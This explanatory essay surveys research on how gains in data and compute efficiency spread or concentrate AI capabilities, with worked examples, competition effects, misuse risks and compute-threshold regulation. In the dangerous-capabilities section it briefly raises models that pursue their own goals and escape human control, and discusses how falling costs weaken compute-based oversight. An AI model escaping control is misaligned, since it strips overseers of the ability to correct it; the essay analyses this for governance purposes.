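# How gains in data and compute efficiency spread or concentrate AI power

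## Better data efficiency: the 2020 analysis by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe

Besides skilled staff, AI developers need two main inputs: training data and computing power. When researchers find a way to reach the same performance with less of either, more people can build AI systems. The same discovery also helps those who already have the most data and computing power to build even better systems. Whether efficiency gains spread or concentrate power over AI depends on which effect is larger.

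A machine-learning system acquires its abilities from examples called training data, such as labelled photographs for an image classifier, text for a language model, or recorded play for a game-playing system. Developers measure performance on examples outside the training data, for instance as the share of new photographs the system labels correctly. Performance generally rises with more training data, though each further batch tends to help less than the last.

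In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) used a simple formal model to test the intuition that methods needing less data help newcomers compete with big AI firms, and found it only partly correct. The intuition arises because a company with many users collects data as a by-product of its business, and a newcomer cannot easily buy the equivalent, so large datasets seem to be a barrier to entry. To show how large the conclusions drawn from such beliefs can be, they cite the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who argued in 2018 that once computing power and engineering talent reach a certain level, the quantity of data decides how accurate an algorithm is, and that this gives China an advantage.

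### The model

Tucker and colleagues write performance as a function f(d), where d is the quantity of data. They assume that more data always improves performance, and that beyond some point each additional example adds less than the one before. They leave the cost of computation out of the model.

Data efficiency is the performance a system reaches from a given amount of training data. The paper describes two simple ways an improvement might change the curve f, which relates performance to the amount of data d. The improvement can act like added data, so that performance becomes f(d + c), as though every developer had received the same c extra examples. Transfer learning fits this case, since a developer first trains a system on another, more plentiful dataset and then adapts it to the task at hand. The improvement can also act like multiplied data, so that performance becomes f(ad) with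 a greater than 1, as though every dataset had grown by the same factor. Better sensors might have this effect, as might active learning, in which the developer picks the most informative examples to train on.

The multiplied form has some later experimental support. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) added controlled amounts of noise to training data and fitted a formula in which the quality of the data changes its effective quantity. The formula predicted the results of further runs well. Effective quantity fell less than proportionally as quality fell, so a developer cannot use a quality score directly as the multiplier a.

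Both forms are cases of a more general one, f(g(d)), where g(d) is always greater than d. Two results follow.

- **The performance effect.** Since g(d) is greater than d and f rises with data, f(g(d)) is greater than f(d). Anyone who keeps the same dataset gets a better system.
- **The access effect.** If g is continuous, there is some dataset d′ smaller than d for which g(d′) is still at least d. Then f(g(d′)) is at least f(d), and a developer can reach the old performance with less data.

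On a graph of performance against data, the two effects are the same movement of one curve, which can be read as a shift upwards (better performance from the same data) or to the left (the same performance from less data). Every efficiency gain in this model therefore produces both effects, and the argument is only about who benefits more from which.

### Two firms

Suppose, as an invented example that is not from the paper, that a system trained on d examples has an error rate of 1/√d. A small firm's system trained on 10,000 examples would err 1% of the time, and a large firm's system trained on 1,000,000 would err 0.1% of the time.

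The firms' systems can be compared by accuracy or by the expected number of tasks a system completes before its first error. Tucker and colleagues give this number as p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of getting a single task right. The table shows both measures before any gain, after a gain that multiplies every firm's data by four, and after a gain that adds 30,000 examples to each firm's data.

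| | Error, small firm | Error, large firm | Accuracy gap | Tasks before an error, small firm | Tasks before an error, large firm | Gap in tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 points | 99 | 999 | 900 |
| Data × 4 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.45 points | 199 | 1,999 | 1,800 |
| Data + 30,000 | 0.5% | 0.099% | 0.40 points | 199 | 1,014 | 815 |

The fourfold gain in data efficiency halves the gap between the firms in accuracy but doubles the gap in the number of tasks completed before an error. The results differ only because the measures do. The large firm makes a tenth as many errors as the small one both before and after the gain. Other curves on which error falls as a power of the data give different figures but the same pattern.

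Added data narrows both gaps, because 30,000 more examples quadruple the small firm's stock but increase the large firm's by only 3%. The access effect also differs. To match the large firm's original error rate, a newcomer needs 250,000 examples instead of a million after the fourfold gain, but 970,000 after the added-data gain. With the added data alone, however, a newcomer can reach an error rate of about 0.58%, which is lower than the small firm's original rate. This kind of efficiency gain therefore lets almost anyone enter the lower end of a market, while the top remains nearly as hard to reach as before.

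### Competition

The access effect brings in several kinds of actors. Tucker and colleagues mention applications where data barely exist, such as translation from ancient languages, and applications where each example is expensive, such as medical tests and robotics. They also point to teams inside large organisations, including government agencies, which could build a prototype from little data and use it to win support for a full project. All of this would tend to narrow the gap between leaders and others. Tasks with a ceiling on performance would tend to do the same, since the leaders eventually run out of room to improve.

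However, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe point out that firms earn different amounts from the same performance. If a better algorithm raises user engagement by 5%, a firm with a hundred million users gains far more than one with a hundred thousand. Economists call assets such as products, customers and market access complements. The firms with the most data often invested in machine learning because they already had these assets, so a general rise in performance may be worth most to them. The argument applies less where the organizations with the most customers don't also have the most data. A hospital group with many patients but few labelled scans, for example, would benefit both from needing less data and from having many patients to serve.

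In a pure winner-take-all market, an efficiency gain does not change which firm wins, because it moves every firm up the same performance curve and leaves their order unchanged. This holds only if all firms have access to the same algorithms and their datasets stay fixed. A firm that keeps a data-efficient method to itself could overtake a rival with more data. Gains can also concentrate a market if a product has value only above some performance threshold and few firms cross it.

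The ceiling argument is also weaker than it looks. Moving from 99% to 99.9% accuracy raises the expected number of tasks before an error from 99 to 999, even though accuracy rises by less than one percentage point. Reaching 99.99% multiplies that number by about ten again. Very reliable systems can also serve as components of other systems. The paper's example is Alipay's Smile to Pay, which lets customers authorise payments with their faces and would be useless if the face recognition were merely good. So a large firm may gain more from its last fraction of a percentage point than a small firm gains from several points. This does not apply where customers care only about average accuracy, so the levelling effect is stronger there.

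Tucker and colleagues find that data efficiency has a mixed influence on competition. They do not estimate the size of any of the effects or conclude which ones dominate, though they allow that the levelling effects may. The individual effects could still be large even if they pull in opposite directions, and the balance between them might differ from one industry to the next.

### Misuse and safety

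When more actors gain access to a capability, one of them is more likely to have malicious aims. Deepfakes, fabricated videos of real people, show how much this risk can depend on data efficiency. A method that needed thousands of hours of footage would threaten few people, but Tucker and colleagues cite a system that worked from as few as 32 video frames, about one second of film.

Defenders also gain access, however, and the performance effect strengthens their tools as well as attackers'. The net result depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more once it is widespread. Software that automatically finds security flaws helps intruders, but developers can run it first and repair the flaws before releasing a product. The result also depends on how quickly people adopt existing defences and whether attackers' or defenders' abilities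 grow faster as efficiency improves. The paper does not settle the net result, which it predicts will vary considerably by domain. That seems right, and it means that wider access cannot generally be assumed to increase misuse.

Systems trained on small datasets may cope worse with unusual inputs, because small datasets contain fewer rare cases to train and test on. But better data efficiency would make human oversight more practical, because people's judgements of a system's behaviour are among the most expensive data to collect.

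### The marginal value of data

The effect of data efficiency on data markets and privacy depends on the marginal value of data, which is the improvement a developer gets from one more example. Tucker and colleagues say that adding data lowers this value because of diminishing returns, while multiplying data raises it "because of the chain rule".

The claim about multiplied data holds only where d·f′(d) rises with d, a condition missing from the paper. By the chain rule, the slope of f(ad) is a·f′(ad). The factor a raises the slope, but the firm is now further along the curve, where f′ is smaller. The new slope is greater than the old one only if ad·f′(ad) is greater than d·f′(d). In the example above, accuracy is 1 − 1/√d, so d·f′(d) is 1/(2√d), which falls as d grows. The fourfold gain therefore halves the marginal value of data. A hundred more examples would have cut the small firm's error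 by about 0.005 percentage points before the gain and about 0.0025 after it.

If performance rises logarithmically with data, d·f′(d) is constant and a gain in data efficiency leaves the marginal value of data unchanged. According to the paper, some researchers had found this relationship, while others had found power laws. If the small firm measures tasks completed before an error instead of accuracy, the marginal value doubles, from about half a task per hundred further examples to one whole task. So the paper's claim can be true or false of the same firm, depending on what its customers pay for.

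If the marginal value of data does rise, firms will be more willing to buy data, guard what they have, and collect kinds that were not worth the cost before. They may pay doctors or lawyers to label examples. They would also have more reason to monitor their users, though spending more on privacy-preserving data collection might also become worthwhile.

A fall in marginal value would not simply reverse this. It would discourage new surveillance, but firms that already have a surveillance system would probably go on using it, since much of the cost lies in building it. Each record would also reveal more, so a retailer might need fewer purchases to infer that a customer is pregnant. The total value of a dataset rises even when the value of the next example falls, so its owner would have a stronger motive to resist requests for deletion.

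The trade in expert labels has grown much as Tucker and colleagues imagined. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports revenue of over $1 billion at one supplier, Surge AI. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes lawyers writing realistic securities filings and consultants drafting market research, with at least hundreds of experts needed for each skill. But Patel attributes this demand to how inefficiently the models learn. If he is right, the market grew without the efficiency gain that Tucker and colleagues had in mind, and such a gain might shrink it.

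### Whether data efficiency has improved

In 2020 Tucker and colleagues knew of no systematic record of data efficiency over time. Dorner's *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) provided one for systems that learn by trial and error. Dorner used published training curves to find how many frames of play successive algorithms needed to reach a fixed score. On Atari video games, sample efficiency (another name for data efficiency) doubled every 10 to 18 months. Over the same period, the most ambitious projects increased their training data from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, and Dorner roughly estimates that this extra data accounted for half of the progress in top scores. Frames from simulated games are almost free, so developers had little reason to use fewer.

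The results for image recognition were less encouraging. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that better algorithms had mostly saved computing power rather than data.

Patel doubts that language models have become much more sample-efficient. He thinks developers have mainly obtained more and better data. A person encounters perhaps 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), a difference that approaches a millionfold. Larger models cannot close this gap. In the standard formula for how language models improve with scale, model size and data contribute separately, and Patel calculates that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data requirement only about tenfold.

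In September 2026 Patel and Han tested part of this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models, combining the publicly known methods for building language models from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from the same or a different year in that period. Better datasets cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han note that the benchmarks were easy, that the study used no synthetic data, and that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They add that much of the value of model research lay in making very large training runs possible.

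*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), which analyzes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, attributes more of the progress to better methods than Patel and Han's experiment did. With the data held fixed, the computing power needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, compared with their 1.24 a year for model improvements. The post estimates the gain from data quality alone at perhaps two to four times since 2019. It attributes much of the rest of the apparent data gain to better use of data, such as training once on a larger set instead of many times on a smaller one.

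These language-model figures measure savings in computing power, so they don't measure data efficiency directly. The 2020 model also distinguishes better data from more data. Tucker and colleagues count a cleaner dataset as an efficiency gain, because each example is more useful, but treat a larger one as only a move along the old curve. The public datasets became both cleaner and larger, from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit in 2019 to filtered selections from the whole web in 2025. Patel's scepticism is about how much a model learns from each example, which is a separate question, so it is compatible with large gains in the paper's sense.

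More recent figures also leave the question open. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's record of its models' loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Patel and Han's comparison stops before this acceleration, and losses by date don't show how much of the fall came from better data rather than better learning or larger training runs.

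Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured data efficiency directly in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text and tested how good a model could become with no limit on computing power. The usual approach, repeating the data and enlarging the model, eventually made results worse because the models began to memorise their training text. Results improved when the researchers made the penalty on large parameter values about thirty times the standard setting, and when they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the combined method needs 5.17 times less data than the standard one to reach the same loss. In further training on mathematical text, 4 billion tokens gave better results than the default method achieved with 73 billion.

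The 5.17 figure is a projection to infinitely many, infinitely large models, which nobody can train. But a single model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's improvement at an eighth of the size, so much of the benefit is achievable in practice. Slowrun, a contest that allows 100 million tokens and unlimited computation, provides similar evidence. *q0* (2026) reports that a starting method there, before the paper's own improvements, matches a reference model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold saving in data.

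So language models can learn more from the same text, at least at small scale, but it is less clear whether the gain lasts at the scale of leading models. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that it will, while *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that repeated, paraphrased or model-generated text becomes a less effective substitute for fresh text as scale increases. Either way, these methods save data by using more computing power, a requirement that Tucker and colleagues left out of their model. A firm with little data can therefore use them to catch up with a data-rich rival only if it has a great deal of computing power.

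## Cheaper training: the compute efficiency model of Pilz, Heim and Brown

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) add the cost of computing to Tucker and colleagues' 2020 model and ask who gains when training an AI model to a given performance becomes cheaper. They keep the access and performance effects and much of the reasoning about competition, and they credit the 2020 paper with introducing many of their ideas. Unlike the earlier model, theirs starts from a budget in dollars and follows actors with different budgets over time as costs fall. They then apply it to capabilities that could do serious harm. A shorter version without the equations, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), appeared at the AI conference AAAI.

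### From dollars to performance

A developer spends i dollars on training compute, the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Hardware price performance, f_h, determines how many operations b the money buys, so b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines the performance p that those operations yield, so p = f_a(b). Together these give

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Pilz and colleagues call the combined function compute efficiency. If a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations, for example, $1 million buys 10²³. Chips that do twice as many operations per dollar raise this to 2 × 10²³. A training method that needs half as many operations improves performance by the same amount as the better chips, though $1 million still buys 10²³ operations. Pilz and colleagues assume that the developer has enough data to use the extra operations.

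Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a language model's loss. A capability is what the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. Performance tends to rise smoothly as compute increases, while capabilities can appear abruptly and are harder to predict.

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

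Better chips and better algorithms both contributed. The price performance of chips used for machine learning doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a factor of 1.4 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the operations needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, these improvements cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year. This fits the two price histories fairly well, since the ImageNet figures imply a factor of about 3.8 a year and Mosaic's claim implies about 3.2. But the decline is less smooth than an annual rate suggests, because algorithmic progress usually comes as separate inventions, with little change in between.

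### Capability X

Pilz and colleagues imagine that a model gains some ability, "Capability X", once its performance passes a certain level. They consider three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier, the highest performance any developer has reached. Secondary actors, such as companies that add AI to their products, spend moderately and don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations.

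At the start, nobody can reach Capability X. An efficiency gain then allows the large investor to reach it. Further gains allow the secondary actor, and eventually the individual, to reach it too, but by then the large investor has achieved a higher level of performance that neither of them can reach. The scenario assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that every efficiency gain reaches everyone, and that actors can use only models they have trained themselves.

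At the rates above, if the large investor first reaches Capability X for $100 million, the cost of reaching it falls to $1 million after about 3.6 years and to $100,000 after about 5.4 years. These figures are only illustrative, because the algorithmic rate comes from image recognition.

These dates depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. An earlier study by Hernandez and Brown, covering image recognition from 2012 to 2019, implies a slower rate of about 1.7 times a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments will remain able to restrain AI development, cites estimates for AI ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. The table combines each rate with the same hardware trend.

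| Algorithmic gain per year | Fall in cost per year, with hardware | Years until $1 million is enough | Years until $100,000 is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 2.5 times | 3.6 times | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 60 times | 85 times | 1.0 | 1.6 |

If spending stays constant, the large investor always has 100 times the budget of the actor with $1 million. In practice, the leaders have spent more and more. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020, and OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023, which is close to tripling every year. If the large investor triples its spending each year, it is spending about $5.4 billion by the time the smaller actor reaches Capability X, and its advantage has grown from 100 times to more than 5,300 times. Pilz and colleagues also cite a slower trend for large investors, a doubling every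 two years, which would raise the advantage to only about 350 times.

The smaller actor reaches Capability X on the same date in all these cases. Access to a fixed capability can therefore spread just as quickly even as the gap in budgets grows enormously.

### What a lead is worth

A bigger budget buys better performance, but the value of that performance depends on the use. When a capability appears abruptly, whoever reaches it first has the advantage. Language models, for instance, became able to add three-digit numbers after fairly small increases in compute. They also had to write well enough before anyone could build a useful chatbot on them. The largest investors may be the only ones with such an ability until costs fall. In the example, it takes 3.6 years before a rival with $1 million can train its own version. Smaller companies can specialise instead. By 2023 some had built models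 that did much worse than GPT-4 on general tests but better in finance or coding.

When performance above a certain ceiling is no more useful, developers with less compute can catch up, as Tucker and colleagues had argued. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a device that obeys a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words. Quickly diminishing returns could also help these developers catch up without a strict ceiling, though whether developers with small budgets eventually catch up across AI in general is a separate dispute.

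Even then, leaders may keep their customers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google, which built its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software in 2023. Customers who rely on such a combination may not switch to a rival with an equally good model. However, Google's advantage with these customers came from products it already had, at a time when OpenAI had the stronger model. The example shows that established products can protect a company from competition, but not that being first with a capability does. The early profits from being first might still protect a company by paying for larger and cheaper operations, or for tactics that exclude competitors.

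In zero-sum competition, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a small lead can be worth a great deal. A trading firm that reacts slightly faster can take nearly all the profit from a brief price difference. The same applies to lawyers in court and to entertainment companies competing for a fixed amount of attention. The leader in trading may therefore keep its advantage as performance nears a ceiling, even though the leader in digit recognition loses it. But the benefit goes to whoever uses the better model, so a developer that sells the same model to both sides of a lawsuit gives neither an edge.

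### Relaxing the assumptions

Growing investment widens the leaders' advantage, as the example showed. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending indefinitely, but Pilz and colleagues expect further increases to extend the leaders' advantage for at least the near future.

Efficiency gains also reach some developers later than others. Large developers can hire many of the best researchers, and they increasingly keep those researchers' findings secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods spread through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. If outsiders in the example got each algorithmic advance a year late, the actor with $1 million would reach Capability X about nine months later, after roughly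 4.4 years instead of 3.6.

Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips and rent some of them to outsiders, but their own teams probably pay less and get them earlier. If AI becomes good at research on chips and algorithms, the developers with the most computing power could run the most automated researchers and so improve their own efficiency faster than anyone else. Data might also run short, which would favour whoever holds a good private collection.

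People can also use a capability without paying to train a model. Many developers offer an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. This spreads use of the model quickly, while the developer can still charge for it, block misuse or withdraw it. Customers normally can't change the model, though some APIs let them partly retrain it.

A developer can instead release the model's weights, the numbers set during training, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Competitors, states or terrorist groups might also steal weights. Anyone who obtains the weights in either way avoids most of the cost, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips for training but only a few to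 run.

In the example, a year of secrecy lengthens the wait from 3.6 years to 4.4, while releasing the weights eliminates it. For any particular capability, a leading developer's decision about release can matter more than how fast training gets cheaper.

### Dangerous capabilities

The same sequence applies to capabilities that could cause serious harm, such as exploiting security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. The largest developers are likely to encounter most of them first. Other developers follow as training gets cheaper, even if the leaders restrict access to their own models. Heim and Pilz call the interval before this spread the "critical period" in their summary of the work, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*.

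Governments and companies can use the interval to prepare. They can screen orders for synthetic DNA or control laboratory equipment, so that knowledge alone is not enough to make a pathogen. The leaders can also use their models for defence. By the time a smaller actor can build a model that finds security flaws, a leader should have a better one and enough computing power to run many more copies of it. The leader could then find the flaws first and help repair them.

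A case from 2026 fits the first part of this pattern. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, this led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. In June, the White House settled on a voluntary scheme.

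The sequence has exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. Similar tools could help design biological weapons, so a dangerous capability might first appear in a small specialised model. Developers may also miss a capability in testing and learn of it only after the model is public.

A better model does not always give a better defence. An excellent protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one, so the value of the interval depends on the offence-defence balance. Pilz and colleagues also raise the problem of models that pursue their own goals and escape human control. A leader could not rely on such a model for defence. If the leader decided not to deploy it, falling costs would eventually let someone less careful build another. A leader that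 slowed down to work on safety would also lose some of its advantage.

### Oversight and its limits

Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should watch the largest developers most closely. They recommend that these developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, assess the risks before release and protect the weights from theft. Governments could also monitor the largest computing clusters, since only these can carry out the largest training runs. Cloud providers could check who their customers are and learn to shut down harmful models quickly.

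Leading developers should also tell governments what they find, so that others can prepare during the interval. Where a capability strongly favours attackers, Pilz and colleagues want governments to develop ways of restricting it before it spreads. These might include tighter controls on access to computing power or a halt to research in particular areas. Developers could also agree to pause, but this would probably work only while few of them have the capability.

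Some of this oversight is now law. In the EU, a general-purpose model counts as a potential systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and place most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). There is no federal equivalent. The European Commission must adjust the EU's threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April it had not committed to doing so.

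Regulators have reason to raise such a threshold as budgets grow and chips improve, because more models pass it, including many that are no longer near the frontier. They also have reason to lower it, because better algorithms let smaller training runs reach capabilities that once required compute above the threshold. A Commission spokesperson acknowledged both developments to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of reaching frontier capabilities with less compute. The EU can partly address this problem by designating smaller models individually. In the three US states, a small company that reaches a dangerous capability cheaply would escape most of the duties.

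Barnett argues that a legal limit on training compute can prevent dangerous models only if advanced models need large clusters that governments can monitor and models below the limit remain safe. Algorithmic progress makes both conditions less likely to hold. Governments can lower the limit, but they then have to track smaller and smaller groups of chips, and the method fails if one consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett therefore thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably also require limits on AI research, which would slow the efficiency gains that Pilz and colleagues mostly treat as given.

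A more immediate objection is that small models already do serious harm. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined test scores for more than 5,000 language models whose weights are public. The model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the computing power needed to repeat past fraud and disinformation campaigns with AI, including a campaign by automated accounts during the Brexit debate. Nearly all would run on consumer hardware. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than the highest estimates.

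Lower thresholds would not solve this problem. Puri found that ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or training recommendation systems takes more computing power than any of the campaigns. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate research and business.

The estimates assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can do the job, which Puri concedes is not fully proven. But in one experiment Puri cites, models with as few as 7 billion were more persuasive on political questions than a human control group. The estimates also cover the cost of running existing models, while Pilz and colleagues address the cost of training new ones and base their case for oversight on the most severe risks. The estimates therefore do not refute the case for overseeing the largest developers, but such oversight does little to prevent fraud with models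 that anyone can already download.

The need for computing power limits some of the harm, since mass surveillance and drone swarms require a great deal of it. It offers less protection against a pathogen, which might take little computing power to design and still kill many people. Puri recommends controls on the laboratories and materials an attacker would need to make one, as do Pilz and colleagues. These controls work the same way however little the model cost to train.

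## Whether developers with small budgets catch up in the long run

Pilz, Heim and Brown expected growing budgets to extend the leaders' advantage, at least for the near future. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that over a longer period the advantage shrinks almost to nothing, even if the leaders' spending grows exponentially and a small developer's stays fixed. Fogelson, Brown and the same three researchers (2026) narrowed that claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, where they proved that whether the small developer catches up depends on how one measures performance.

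### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach and colleagues imagine two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. One keeps spending $1,000 on each new model. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, roughly as the largest developers did between 2010 and 2022. Each year, better chips multiply both developers' effective compute by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 3.92 a year for the developer with the fixed budget and 14 for the one with the growing budget.

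A formula fitted to earlier language models turns compute C into loss L:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor. Human text is partly unpredictable, so no model can do better than this however much compute it gets. The rest is avoidable loss, which starts at 0.85 for both developers. After t years the gap between them is

0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

| Year | Larger budget as a multiple of the smaller | Avoidable loss, fixed budget | Avoidable loss, growing budget | Gap | Ratio of avoidable losses |
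| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 | 67 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.012 | 0.00024 | 0.01 | 52 |

The gap peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years. The better model then assigns about 22% more probability, on average, to the actual next word than the weaker model does. After twenty years the difference is about 1%.

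The gap can never exceed the small developer's own avoidable loss, which halves every 3.3 years. Even a rival with infinite compute would have a loss only 0.10 lower in year ten. The growth rate of the larger budget therefore makes little difference in the end, as Gundlach and colleagues find. That budget could not keep growing at this rate anyway, since by year twenty it would exceed $100 trillion, about what the world economy produces in a year. The exponent matters more, and with an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap peaks after about ten years.

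Few people care about loss itself, so the paper also converts it into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap in scores again widens and then closes. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the large developer's advantage lasts longer.

Another calculation in the paper makes the final gap look less small. It estimates how much human text an ideal observer would need to see to decide, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts the text better. This amount is inversely proportional to the gap in loss. For the gaps in the table, it rises from about 13 tokens at the peak to about 220 tokens, still only a long paragraph, after twenty years.

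The gap closes faster for people who use models without training them. Gundlach and colleagues use a cautious estimate that the price of using a model of a given quality has fallen by a factor of 9 each year. Someone with a fixed budget per token can therefore run a model about nine times larger each year, and developers normally use about 81 times as much compute to train a model that size. This user can soon afford the best model, provided that somebody has trained it and lets others use it.

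Their data fit this part of the argument better than the part about training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best models at any price. The researchers had no figures for training compute, so they used the number of parameters instead, which they knew only for open-weight models. In that comparison, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, and they call the result inconclusive. Even the convergence between cheaper models and the best ones is weak evidence about AI in general, because scores on a test with a maximum of 100% must converge eventually.

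### Bounded and unbounded measures

Fogelson and colleagues turn that last point into a theorem. If a performance measure has a maximum, such as 100% correct, and performance never falls as compute grows, then both developers approach the same highest value as their compute grows without limit, and the gap between them disappears. The theorem also applies to loss, because loss has a minimum.

For an unbounded measure, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The proof requires that the measure's slope, plotted against log log C, eventually only rises or only falls. To see where the log log C limit comes from, let the small developer's compute grow as aᵗ and the large developer's as bᵗ, with b greater than a.

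- If the measure is log C, the developers score t·log a and t·log b, and the gap grows every year.
- If the measure is log log C, they score log t + log log a and log t + log log b. The log t cancels, which leaves a constant gap of log(log b / log a). This is about 0.66 at the rates above.

Developers will converge on any measure that grows more slowly than log log C, where C is the amount of compute. But log log C already grows extremely slowly, since squaring the amount of compute adds only 0.69 to it. A measure that gains a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute grows much faster, so the gap between developers on that measure widens forever.

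However, many bounded measures have an unbounded counterpart that describes the same ability. Benchmark scores are one example. If a question takes T tokens to answer and every token must be right, a model with a small avoidable loss ℓ has roughly an ℓT chance of getting the question wrong. The score can only approach 100%, but the error rate can keep falling by orders of magnitude, from 1% to 0.1% to 0.01%. Each halving of the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute.

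In games, a player's strength can rise without limit while its win rate against a given opponent levels off near 100%. In a standard rating system, a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the combined strength of both players. A program 99 times as strong as its opponent therefore wins 99% of games, and one 999 times as strong wins 99.9%. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so anyone who only wants to beat humans no longer needs a supercomputer, but the supercomputer still has an advantage when it plays against the phone.

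The most important pair for AI agents is success rate and task length. If a task has n steps, each with an independent chance ε of a fatal error, the longest task a model completes with probability q is

n ≈ −log q / ε.

A model that errs on 1% of steps can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time, and one that errs on 0.1% can complete a task of about 693 steps half the time. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task ten times longer, much as it multiplied the number of tasks completed before an error in the 2020 analysis. On a ten-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from 90% to 99%.

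If errors are proportional to avoidable loss, a model built with the growing budget can handle tasks 7 times as long as one built with the fixed budget in year ten, and 52 times as long in year twenty, even though the gap in loss falls from 0.09 to 0.01 over that decade.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with data from METR, a research group that rates software tasks by how long they take people. The length of task that leading models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months. They assume that a developer whose budget stopped growing in March 2023 follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their published constants give these results:

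| Years after March 2023 | Task length, frontier | Task length, fixed budget | Success on a four-hour task, frontier | Success on a four-hour task, fixed budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |
| 15 | 5.4 million hours | 1,750 hours | nearly 100% | 99.5% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. An engineer who checks an agent's code every four hours would notice a large difference between the models in year five but almost none in year fifteen, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible project would see the difference grow throughout.

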